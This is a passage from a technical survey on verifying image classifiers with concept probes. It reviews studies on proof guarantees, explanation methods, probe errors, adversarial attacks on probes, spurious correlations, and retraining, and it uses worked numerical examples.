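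The rule that trucks are more rectangular than patterned had the smallest violation in the first two boxes, while the rule that they have more wheels than colored eyes had a large one. Violations were smaller in the box of correctly classified trucks than in the box of all pictures classified as trucks. The box of correctly classified trucks lies inside the other, and a maximum over a smaller set cannot be larger, so this difference does not show that the network uses better reasons when it is right.

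The boxes for smaller groups generally had even lower violations, and the rules that failed differed from box to box. No rule failed in two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes, but each of these three boxes contained a single activation vector, so the solver had tested only one point.

In an appendix, Mangal and colleagues applied the method to CLIP itself, used as a classifier. They centered each box on the average activation vector of a class and extended it 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations in each of the 512 coordinates. The solver found a counterexample in every case. The largest violation was around 0.3 in the smallest boxes and around 6 in the largest.

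These counterexamples are weak evidence against CLIP because the boxes allow much larger shifts in the comparison between two concepts than typical pictures show. A rough calculation gives the scale. If the 512 coordinates were independent and contributed equally to the comparison, setting them all to their least favorable values at once could shift it by $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$ of its own standard deviations, multiplied by the size of the box in standard deviations. The shift could reach 5.7 standard deviations in the smallest box and 45 in the largest.

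The boxes might still contain hardly any real pictures. If the coordinates were independent and normally distributed, each would be within two standard deviations of its average for about 95 percent of pictures, but all 512 would be for only about 4 pictures in 100 billion. Real activations are correlated, so the true share is probably higher. Mangal and colleagues checked their boxes by generating pictures from the average vector for "car", and these had recognizable features of cars. This suggests that the center of the box represents cars, but the solver's worst violations lie on the boundary.

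Mangal and colleagues concluded that proofs are possible for large networks but hold only in small regions, and that many violations came from noise in the boxes. The reachable set of a perturbation ball would be a better-defined region, but computing or enclosing it would require analyzing the convolutional layers that these studies left out.

### What the proof covers when the characterizer makes mistakes

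A proof about pictures in which a characterizer detects a right bend may not cover every picture of a right bend, because the characterizer can be wrong. Cheng and colleagues first assume a perfect characterizer, then replace that assumption with a statistical guarantee. They divide all pictures into four groups, whose probabilities add up to 1.

| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
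| Characterizer answers "yes" | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
| Characterizer answers "no" | $\gamma$ | $1 - \alpha - \beta - \gamma$ |

The solver considers only vectors for which the characterizer answers "yes". False alarms, with probability $\beta$, can make the rule harder to prove but do not weaken a successful proof. Missed bends, with probability $\gamma$, are outside the proof. If the proof succeeds and the monitor stays silent, a picture can therefore break the rule only if it belongs to this group, which gives

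$$P(\text{right bend and far-left steering, without a warning}) \le \gamma.$$

Cheng and colleagues describe this as a guarantee with probability $1 - \gamma$. They also require the network to behave safely on every bend the characterizer missed in its training data, since any exception would already be a known violation.

Because $\gamma$ is a share of all pictures, the guarantee can sound stronger than it is. If 5 percent of pictures show right bends and the characterizer misses a tenth of them, $\gamma$ is 0.005. The guarantee is then 99.5 percent, although the network could steer far left in one right bend out of ten. For a driver approaching a right bend, the share of right bends that the characterizer misses, $\gamma/(\alpha + \gamma)$, is more informative.

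A useless characterizer can even make the proof easier. If it always outputs "no", no vector satisfies $h(z) = 1$, and the solver immediately proves any rule. If 5 percent of pictures showed right bends, the guarantee would still be 95 percent.

$\gamma$ also has to be estimated from pictures that the characterizer was not trained on. If the characterizer misses no bends in 3,000 independent pictures, then $\gamma$ is at most about 0.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This bound applies to pictures from the same source, so a bound estimated on one highway may not hold on a mountain road. It also doesn't apply to pictures that an attacker has chosen to fool the characterizer.

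Some properties were almost impossible to detect from activations near the output. Characterizers for vehicles in neighboring lanes, for example, did little better than a coin flip. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the network's tendency to discard information irrelevant to its output. A linear layer can discard the component of its input orthogonal to its row space, and ReLUs can discard more. If a property is present in 40 percent of pictures and the characterizer guesses with even odds, $\gamma$ is 20 percent.

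This result supports Dankworth and Schwalbe's plan to place each probe at the layer where its concept is easiest to detect. A probe at an earlier layer may recover the information, but the solver then has more layers to analyze. Dankworth and Schwalbe also mention a more computationally demanding approach from 2022, in which Xie, Kersting and Neider trained separate networks to recognize the concepts. Such a network can detect information that the classifier has discarded, but a verifier has to analyze both networks starting from the same pixels.

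### Testing fuzzy rules on individual pictures

The rules in Dankworth and Schwalbe's proposal grew out of earlier work on road safety. In her doctoral thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), Schwalbe examined requirements such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". An object detector may have an output for pedestrians but none for eyes, so Schwalbe added the missing concepts by training small models on the detector's hidden layers, using an improved version of Fong and Vedaldi's method.

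The detector and the concept models together give each rule a fuzzy truth value for a picture. For example, the scores at some location might be 0.9 for "eye" and 0.2 for "obstacle". If we read the rule as "not an eye, or an obstacle" and use product logic, its truth value is $1 - 0.9 \cdot 0.8 = 0.28$. A value this low could mean that the detector missed a pedestrian, or that the concept model mistook something else for an eye.

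This test compares two outputs that should agree, so it needs no correct labels while the system is running. Schwalbe reports that it uncovered a substantial number of errors. But it evaluates one image at a time, so a high truth value gives no guarantee for other images, even very similar ones. The attacks in the 2025 proposal extend the test by searching nearby inputs.

### Finding the concepts that decide a prediction

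*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from Mangal's group, looks for the concepts behind a prediction instead of checking rules written in advance. It gives two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction whichever other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was an abductive explanation, which suggests that the network relied on the background.

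To erase concepts, they map the classifier's activation vector into CLIP's space, change it there and map the result back. One of their three erasure methods makes the smallest change that reduces the scores of the erased concepts to zero and leaves the other scores as they were. If $C$ is the matrix with the concept vectors as columns and $t$ contains the desired scores, the new vector is

$$r = z - C\,(C^\top C)^+\,(C^\top z - t),$$

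where the plus sign denotes the pseudoinverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse when that does not exist. For example, let $z = (1, 1)$, with concept vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The two scores are 1 and 1.4. Erasing the first concept while keeping the second score at 1.4 gives $r = (0, 1.75)$. The second coordinate has to grow because the two concepts overlap, and no real picture need produce the resulting vector.

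In principle, checking that a set of concepts is sufficient requires testing every combination of the remaining concepts. With 200 concepts and a set of two, there are $2^{198}$ combinations. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming monotonicity, meaning that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. They then only need to erase all the other concepts together and run the head once.

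The assumption can fail even for a linear head. Suppose the "truck" score is $2 \cdot \text{wheels} + 2 \cdot \text{metallic}$ and the "plane" score is $3 \cdot \text{wings}$, and all three concepts have strength 1. The original prediction is "truck", by 4 to 3. If only "wheels" remains, the prediction is still "truck", by 2 to 0, so "wheels" passes the test. But restoring "wings" changes the prediction to "plane", by 3 to 2, so "wheels" alone is not sufficient.

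Canizales and colleagues tested the assumption by adding up to ten random concepts to sets that had passed. For abductive explanations, the prediction stayed the same in 53 to 99 percent of checks, depending on the network and the group of pictures. The lowest figure was for satellite pictures of rivers that a ResNet18 had misclassified as annual crops. These sets are therefore sufficient only in a statistical sense. Minimal contrastive explanations do not need the assumption, as long as every smaller set fails the test. If erasing only part of a set changed the prediction, that part would itself be a smaller explanation.

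Abductive explanations can also be checked without the assumption if the head is linear and concepts are erased with the formula above. If the maps to and from CLIP's space are affine, each class score depends linearly on the entries of $t$. The worst combination for a given rival class then restores every optional concept that favors the rival and erases every one that favors the original class. Checking this combination for each rival gives an exact answer without going through all the combinations.

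The experiments covered CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19 on RIVAL-10 and EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures. The main results cover four groups of pictures, and in each group at least one erasure method accounted for every picture with five or fewer explanations. Canizales and colleagues had first excluded pictures whose prediction changed even with all concepts kept, so this result does not show that five explanations account for all of the network's behavior. Explanations with one or two concepts usually applied to more pictures than longer ones. Some explanations made little sense, such as "fairy" and "coal" for fields of annual crops in CLIP. The affine map cannot have caused these two, because CLIP itself was the network under study.

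In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (AAAI 2026), Soria, Chihani and colleagues obtained sufficient conditions without assuming monotonicity. They studied ProtoPNet, which compares parts of an image with learned examples called prototypes. Each prototype's activation is its greatest similarity to any part of the image, and a linear layer turns the activations into class scores.

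ProtoPNet explains a decision by listing the prototypes with the highest activations, often ten. Soria and colleagues use a made-up example to show why such a list can be insufficient. A picture of a royal penguin has the activations (1, 3, 1, 8, 2), where the 8 belongs to "royal beak". The scores are 115 for royal penguin and 47 for emperor penguin. With the activations (6, 7, 1, 8, 2), "royal beak" is still the strongest prototype and the score for royal penguin stays at 115, but the score for emperor penguin rises to 137, so the prediction changes to emperor penguin.

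Their method keeps adding information until no rival class can score higher than the predicted class. One version adds the distance between one part of the image and one prototype at each step. By the triangle inequality, this also limits the distances from that part to the other prototypes. If a part is at distance 1 from one prototype, and a second prototype is at distance 5 from the first, then the part must be between 4 and 6 away from the second. These limits give ranges for the activations. For each rival, the method takes the values within these ranges that are least favorable to the predicted class and compares the two class scores, which is easy because the last layer is linear.

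Ten prototypes were usually too few to guarantee a prediction. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a guarantee required the 41.4 strongest prototypes on average. On a collection of 200 bird species, it required 239.3. The version based on distances needed only 8.7 pairs of picture parts and prototypes on CIFAR-10 but 10,653 on the birds. For misclassified birds, it needed all 98,000 available pairs. The guarantees hold for every picture that meets the conditions, but conditions this long are hard for a person to use, and a prototype may not match a concept that people would recognize.

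### How these methods differ from tracing half-spaces

The table compares what each method examines. The last row describes the half-space approach when it is combined with a perturbation ball.

| Method | Concept condition | Activation vectors examined | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | "yes" from a trained network | region around training activations | linear constraints with yes-or-no variables |
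| Mangal and colleagues | half-space comparing two concepts | box around observed activations | linear program |
| Schwalbe | fuzzy truth value | those of individual pictures | evaluation of the rule |
| Canizales and colleagues | some concept scores set to zero | altered versions of a picture's vector | one run of the head per set |
| Soria and colleagues | distances to prototypes | all vectors that meet the conditions | bounds on distances and class scores |
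| Tracing half-spaces | half-spaces at one or more layers | all those that the perturbation ball produces | preimages or reachable sets |

Mangal and colleagues' representation of concepts is the closest to the one here, but their check corresponds to only the last backward step, through a single linear layer. Cheng and colleagues' solver has to handle ReLUs after the concept layer but doesn't connect concepts from different layers. Soria and colleagues' conditions describe balls and spheres around prototypes, so their regions have curved boundaries. None of the five studies starts with a perturbation ball and follows it through the early layers, where most of the computation would be for an early concept such as "red".

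### The evaluation that Dankworth and Schwalbe planned

In their 2025 plan, Dankworth and Schwalbe proposed training simple networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). For ImageNet, they chose seven existing classifiers from the Inception and ResNet families, including three trained with adversarial examples.

The planned rules included "red, octagon and stop label together imply stop sign" and "the digit 1 implies a line". Another was that a picture cannot be both a 1 and a 2. This rule involves no hidden concepts, and a network that always chooses the single highest score cannot break it, so it is a meaningful test only if the network can accept several classes at once.

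For comparison, they selected five recent attacks: SGM, VMI-FGSM, VNI-FGSM, L2T and BSR. The papers that introduced these attacks focus on adversarial examples that also fool networks other than the one used to create them. They planned to measure accuracy, overlap between predicted and correct regions, agreement with the rules, and the success of attacks and defenses. They did not plan to use a formal verifier or to measure how long reachability analysis takes, so the plan would not have tested the expected speedup.

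Retraining the network can change what the probes detect, so Dankworth and Schwalbe suggested either freezing the network up to the probe's layer or retraining the probes along with it. They planned to measure the probes' accuracy afterwards.

The follow-up of October 2026 tested attacks and retraining on the digits and the traffic signs but left out ImageNet.

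## When the half-space does not match the concept

A proof about concept half-spaces is a statement about activation vectors, while the people who rely on it care about signs. The argument from one to the other has two premises, in which a probe "responds" if its score reaches the threshold:

1. Whenever both the "red" and the "octagonal" probe respond to a permitted input, the network outputs "stop sign".
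2. Both probes respond to every permitted input that shows a red octagon.

Together, these premises imply that the network misclassifies no permitted red octagon. Reachability analysis can prove premise 1. Premise 2 also depends on what the images show, which someone has to judge by looking at them.

As with Cheng and colleagues' characterizer, missed octagons weaken the conclusion but false alarms do not. The reverse is true for the rule "not octagonal implies not stop sign". If the "octagonal" probe responds to a round sign, the proof doesn't cover that sign, and the network may classify it as a stop sign.

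If premise 2 holds, concept constraints save no work in a small perturbation ball. Suppose the ball surrounds a photograph of a stop sign and is too small for anyone to notice a change. Every picture in it then shows a red octagon. Under premise 2, both probes respond throughout the ball, so the constraints exclude nothing and the rule is the same as ordinary robustness. The constraints can exclude part of the ball only if the probes fail to detect some of these red octagons.

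In the worked example with two inputs, the constraint $z_1 \ge 0.5$ made the proof possible by excluding the misclassified input (1, 0). If that input still looked red to a person, the proof would not cover a red sign that the network misclassifies. Excluding inputs can avoid this problem only if the permitted changes are large enough to visibly remove the concept, for example by repainting the sign.

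### Three kinds of counterexample

Dankworth and Schwalbe point out that a counterexample to "red and octagonal implies stop sign" can arise because the network predicts the wrong class, a probe misdetects its concept, or both. For example, the probes for "red" (some red on the sign) and "octagonal" may both respond to a picture that the network classifies as "give way".

| What the picture shows | What is wrong |
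|---|---|
| a stop sign | the class |
| a give-way sign, which is a triangle with a red border | the "octagonal" probe |
| a speed-limit sign, which is a disc with a red border | the class and the "octagonal" probe |

All three rows have the same outputs, so only the image distinguishes the kinds of counterexample. Within a small ball around the original photograph, the photograph's label still applies, because a change too small to see doesn't turn a triangle into an octagon. For larger changes, someone has to look at the new image and judge what it shows.

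Retraining the network makes sense if it predicted the wrong class, but if the probe is wrong, it makes more sense to replace the probe. Training the network to satisfy the rule on the second picture, where the probe is wrong, would make it classify a give-way sign as a stop sign.

### Errors that an attacker chooses

A probe's test accuracy is an average over pictures that nobody chose to fool it, whereas a perturbation ball also contains the pictures an attacker would choose. As a simple example, suppose a probe is linear in the pixels themselves and has 12,288 weights, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel value goes up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically changes by about 0.011. If every value instead moves by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 1.23, 111 times as much. A probe could therefore pass a test with random noise and still fail on almost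 every picture under attack.

For probes on hidden layers, the effect also depends on how the network changes the perturbation. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues studied this in five convolutional networks in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024). They took 50 pictures from each of eight ImageNet classes and used three gradient-based attacks to push every picture toward each of the other seven classes, producing 42,000 attacked pictures. They also tested adversarial patches, which change only one area of a picture.

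The cosine similarity between the original and attacked activations fell faster and faster with depth. In the last layers compared in ResNet50 and MobileNet, it came close to 0.2, an angle of about 78 degrees, for the two attacks that caused the largest changes. A late probe receives a very different vector after such an attack, which is a reason to attach the probe for "red" to an early layer. An early probe can still fail, because even a small change can move the activation across the boundary if it points along the probe's weights.

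Mikriukov and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns in the activations, without using concept labels. When an attack made ResNet18 classify fire trucks as taxis, a pattern that had previously marked windshields shifted to different areas, and a new pattern appeared that they could not interpret. Because they did not train probes for named concepts, these results don't show how often a "red" probe would fail.

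Their most useful result for concept half-spaces is that moving the activations along one or two main components of the perturbation was enough to raise the target class and lower the original one. Attacks with the same target had similar components, even when their methods and starting classes differed. If $m$ is a unit vector in such a direction, moving a distance $t$ along it changes a probe's score by $t\,(w \cdot m)$. When $w \cdot m$ is near zero, the attack changes the class while "red" stays, which breaks the rule. When it is strongly negative, "red" disappears along with "stop sign" and the rule still holds.

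An attacker can also tamper with the pictures that define the concept. Brown and Kvinge (2023), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, changed each pixel value of these pictures by at most 8/255. One version of the attack moved the pictures' activations toward the average for unrelated pictures. After this attack on pictures of scaly textures, scales appeared much less important for snakes under TCAV. The other version moved the activations toward those of another concept. Moving the activations of corgi pictures toward those of a honeycomb texture made "corgi" seem important for the class "honeycomb".

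Perturbations designed for one layer often worked at other layers. Those designed on the network InceptionV1 also made stripes seem less important for recognizing zebras in MobileNetV2 and in all but one of the tested blocks of a vision transformer. Even random noise in the example pictures changed the results.

TCAV scores don't depend on the offset, so these results don't show how many pictures crossed the half-space's boundary. But if a developer trains a probe on such examples, a verifier can prove a correct statement about a region that doesn't match the concept. The attack requires access to the example pictures, which a developer can protect more easily than the pictures from a car's camera.

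Work from 2025 and 2026 has begun to explain and measure these weaknesses. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, treat the concept vector as random, because it depends on which pictures someone happens to collect. For a vector that is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, they derive

$$\mathbb{E}[w] = \mu_2 - \mu_1, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(w) = \frac{1}{n_1}\Sigma_1 + \frac{1}{n_2}\Sigma_2.$$

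Index 2 marks the $n_2$ pictures with the concept, and index 1 marks the $n_1$ pictures without it. Each group has mean activation $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Collecting more pictures shrinks the concept vector's covariance, but its mean still depends on $\mu_1$, so using random noise instead of road scenes as the "not red" examples gives a different vector, however many examples there are. Schnoor and colleagues also constructed vectors that pushed TCAV's sensitivities toward chosen signs. They present this as a worst case and leave a general study of robustness to later work.

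Concept bottleneck models compute the class from predicted concepts. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) introduces attacks that change these concept values directly, and finds standard models highly vulnerable. These attacks test the step from concepts to class, but not whether a small change to the image can produce the altered concept values, which is what matters in a perturbation ball.

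### Correlated concepts

A probe can also be wrong without any attack. A "red" probe may partly detect traffic signs if most of the red objects in its training pictures are traffic signs.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how much probes rely on such correlations, using 148 kinds of object and a late layer of ResNet50. For each object, they trained an ordinary probe and collected pictures that it wrongly classified as containing the object. They then trained a second probe to recognize these pictures. The second probe never saw the object during training, but on average it detected the object with 74 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary probe.

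Another test replaced the backgrounds with random pictures. The ordinary probe's accuracy fell from 0.829 to 0.551, barely better than guessing. Some of this drop may have occurred because the composite pictures look unnatural. All the concepts were objects, and a probe for a color at an early layer might do better. Still, the results show that a probe can be highly accurate on ordinary pictures even if its boundary depends largely on the background.

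*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this problem can persist even when the activations contain enough information to identify the concept perfectly. The proof concerns probes that maximize the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training points. If another feature also separates those nearest points, using it widens the margin, so the probe gives it some weight.

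For example, let $z_1$ measure redness and $z_2$ measure how much an object looks like a traffic sign. The training set has a red sign at (1, 1), a gray wall at (−1, −1) and a bright red car at (4, −1). Redness alone separates the red objects from the wall with a margin of 1, but the boundary $z_1 + z_2 = 0$ has a margin of $\sqrt{2}$, so training selects that boundary. The probe then classifies a duller red car at (1, −2) as not red and a blue sign at (−1, 2) as red. The bright red car in the training set does not prevent these errors because it is too far from the boundary to affect where the boundary lies.

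Kumar and colleagues detect the problem by comparing the probe's accuracy with that of a probe that ignores the correlation, on pictures where the correlation fails. For "red", these are red objects that are not signs and signs that are not red. If the first probe is right on 60 percent of them and the second on 90 percent, the spuriousness score is $|1 - 0.6/0.9| = 0.33$. One can estimate the second probe's accuracy by training a probe on signs only, so that being a sign no longer helps to predict "red".

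Stop signs are usually the only octagonal signs in a traffic-sign collection, so a probe trained on one can't distinguish "octagonal" from "stop sign". The rule "stop sign implies octagonal" then comes close to "stop sign implies stop sign", which a network can satisfy without having learned anything about shapes. To separate the two concepts, the probe's training set would need octagons that are not stop signs, such as windows, tables or blank panels.

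### Readable and used

A concept is readable if a probe can recover it from the activations, and used if changing it would change the classifier's output. A concept can be readable without being used. For example, a probe can read "red" perfectly from $z_1$ even if the "stop sign" score depends only on $z_2$.

A proof that the rule holds doesn't show that the classifier uses the concept. The rule would also hold if, for example, the network output "stop sign" throughout the ball because of the lettering, while "red" was present but had no effect.

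One way to test whether a classifier uses a concept is to remove the concept from the activations and check whether accuracy falls. Kumar and colleagues show that this test can mislead, because the removal relies on a probe. In the example with cars and signs, the probe's direction is $w = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Removing it replaces $z$ with $z - (w \cdot z)w$, which sends the red sign at (1, 1) to (0, 0). A classifier that used only $z_2$ can no longer recognize the sign, so a tester would wrongly conclude that it had used "red".

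Kumar and colleagues confirmed this on text classifiers they had trained not to use a given concept. On an artificial dataset, repeatedly removing the concept eventually reduced such a classifier's accuracy to 50 percent, no better than guessing. They did not test image networks, but their proof does not depend on the type of input.

### What a safety margin costs

The simplest response to these problems is to lower the probe's threshold so that it misses fewer red objects. Schnoor and colleagues' model can be used to calculate how much more often the probe would then mistake other objects for red ones. They assume that scores follow one normal distribution for pictures with the concept and another for pictures without it. This assumption closely matched the measured scores for "blue" against random noise in a ResNet-18, although that is an easy distinction.

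Suppose the mean score is 1.5 for red pictures and −1.5 for others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. In the last two columns of the table, an attacker can move any score by up to 1 in either direction.

| Threshold | Red pictures missed | False alarms among other pictures | Missed under attack | False alarms under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.6% | 69.1% | 6.7% |
| 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
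| −1 | 0.6% | 30.9% | 6.7% | 69.1% |
| −2 | 0.02% | 69.1% | 0.6% | 93.3% |

Lowering the threshold from 0 to −1 offsets the attacker's effect on missed pictures, but the attacker can then cause a false alarm on more than two thirds of the pictures that are not red. Even without an attack, if 5 percent of pictures are red, about six out of seven alarms at this threshold are false. The proof has to cover all of these pictures, and many of the counterexamples will be errors of the probe.

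Rules with several concepts need wider margins. At a threshold of 0, two such probes with independent errors would miss at least one concept in 12.9 percent of red octagons. For "not octagonal implies not stop sign", the margin must go in the other direction, because a higher threshold puts more signs on the "not octagonal" side. A rule that applies in both directions therefore needs two thresholds for the same concept.

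For a single labelled photograph, a verifier can find a sufficient margin by computing a lower bound on the probe's score over the perturbation ball. If the threshold is at or below this bound, the probe responds to every picture in the ball. This establishes premise 2 for that ball, but the concept constraint no longer excludes anything.

### Other replies

Using several probes helps if they make different mistakes. If three probes each missed 6.7 percent of red pictures and their errors were independent, counting a picture as red when any of the three responds would miss only 0.03 percent of red pictures, although the analysis would have to handle a union of three half-spaces. But probes trained on the same pictures and the same network share many errors, and Brown and Kvinge's perturbations often worked across layers and even across networks.

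Another approach combines information from several layers into one concept vector. *GCAV* (2025) reports that such a vector resisted an attack meant to make "dotted" seem important for zebras. The case study covered one concept and one attacked layer, and it concerned explanations, so it doesn't show that the concept's boundary would hold in a perturbation ball.

Better training can make a probe depend less on the background. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes to match outlines of the object, with the same weights at every location. On random backgrounds, these reached an accuracy of 0.607, compared with 0.551 for ordinary probes, but their accuracy on normal pictures was only 0.728. The tests covered noise, flipping, loss of color and new backgrounds, none of them chosen to fool the probe. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* reports that a training penalty made concept bottleneck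 models substantially more robust. However, a probe on a frozen network can improve less, because its training can't alter how much a perturbation changes the activations.

A runtime monitor like Cheng and colleagues' can miss an attack, because an attacked picture can stay inside the region covered by the proof and still be on the wrong side of a probe's boundary. A monitor could also compare an early and a late "red" probe, since attacks usually disturb late layers more. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest using changes in concepts to detect attacks, but they did not test this. They note that many defenses fail against attackers who adapt to them. An attacker who knows that the monitor compares the two probes could try to keep them in agreement.

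The safest reply is to claim only that every permitted input whose activations lie in these two half-spaces gets the output "stop sign". If the proof is correct, this is true whatever the probes have learned. This claim can help developers compare two versions of a classifier or find inconsistent behavior. A claim about red octagons needs separate evidence of how many of them the probes miss, like the $\gamma$ in Cheng and colleagues' guarantee.

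### Retraining can invalidate a probe

Retraining a network on counterexamples changes its activations, but an old probe keeps its weights and offset. The probe can therefore fail even if the network's outputs stay the same. For example, the earlier probe has the half-space $2z_1 - z_2 - 1 \ge 0$, and a red picture with the activation vector (2, 1) scores 2. Suppose retraining multiplies all activations in this layer by 0.3 and divides the next layer's weights by 0.3. The two changes cancel, so every output is unchanged. But the picture's vector is now (0.6, 0.3) and its score is −0.1, which puts it outside the half-space.

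Dankworth and Schwalbe's first remedy is to freeze the network up to the probe's layer. This keeps the probe's output the same for every possible input, including those where it is wrong, but leaves fewer layers to improve. If the probe for "octagonal" reads layer 3 of a four-layer network, only the last layer can still be trained. If an attack then gives a stop sign the same layer-3 activations as another sign, no change to the last layer can separate the two signs.

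The second remedy is to retrain the network and the probes, together or in alternation. This lets all layers improve but requires concept labels as well as class labels. Images with invisible changes can keep the original photograph's labels. Training can satisfy the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign" by lowering a probe's score instead of raising the "stop sign" score. To prevent this, developers can train the probes only on concept labels and keep them fixed while using the rule to update the network. Each new probe defines a new half-space, so developers must measure its errors and repeat any proof that relied on the old half-space.
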